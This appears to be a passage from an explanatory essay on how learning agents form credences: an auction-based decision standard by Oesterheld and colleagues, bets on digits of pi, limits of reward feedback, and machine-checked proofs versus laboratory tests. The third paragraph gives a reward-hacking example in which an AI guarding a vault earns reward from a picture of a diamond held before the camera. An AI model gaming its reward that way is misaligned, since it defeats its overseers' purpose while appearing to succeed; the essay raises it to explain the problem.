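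The same argument covers bets on distant binary digits of pi. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the agent learns to assign a value of 0.5 to a ticket that pays 1 when the digit is 1. It also learns to avoid Dutch books in the long run, because it eventually earns at least as much as it would from any option that an efficient method can identify as safe.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. The program holds an auction for each decision, in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its funds. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the actual reward. Small allowances let bankrupt hypotheses bid again. The rewards don't have to be computable, unlike the outputs of a deductive process, so they could depend on coin tosses or the weather.

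Rewards provide quick, accurate feedback on how much reward an action brought, but much less information about why. If the owner of the vault rewards the AI system whenever the camera shows a diamond, a picture of a diamond in front of the lens brings the same reward as the diamond itself. Testing hypotheses by acting on them can also be dangerous. Someone deciding which mushrooms to eat shouldn't keep testing every hypothesis that predicts a delicious meal, and a theory that assumes there will always be another decision can't account for a fatal mistake.

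It is also unclear how well the agent's estimates have to fit together. Oesterheld and colleagues were inspired partly by logical induction, but they leave open whether a modified version of their standard would imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

### Checking answers without trusting their source

Whether a proof passes a machine check doesn't depend on who wrote it, what they wanted or how many people agree with them. An AI system can try thousands of arguments for a theorem and keep the one that passes, and each failure is as reliable a label as the success. Most empirical work doesn't allow this, because each new label takes an experiment, a wait or an expert's time.

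Developers can generate as many problems about invented proteins as they like and have a program mark every answer, but predictions about real proteins have to be tested in a laboratory. This difference may help explain why recent models found the exact credences for Filbry and colleagues' invented proteins but appeared to overreact to the real laboratory results in Akke and colleagues' experiments, though the models and tasks also differed.

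Proof can still settle part of an empirical question. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel has a certain strength and its joints behave as assumed. A program can check every step of the proof, however long it is. But somebody has to pull samples of the steel apart in a testing machine to find out whether it is that strong. Because the test destroys the samples, the engineer has to infer from them the strength of the untested bars used in the bridge.
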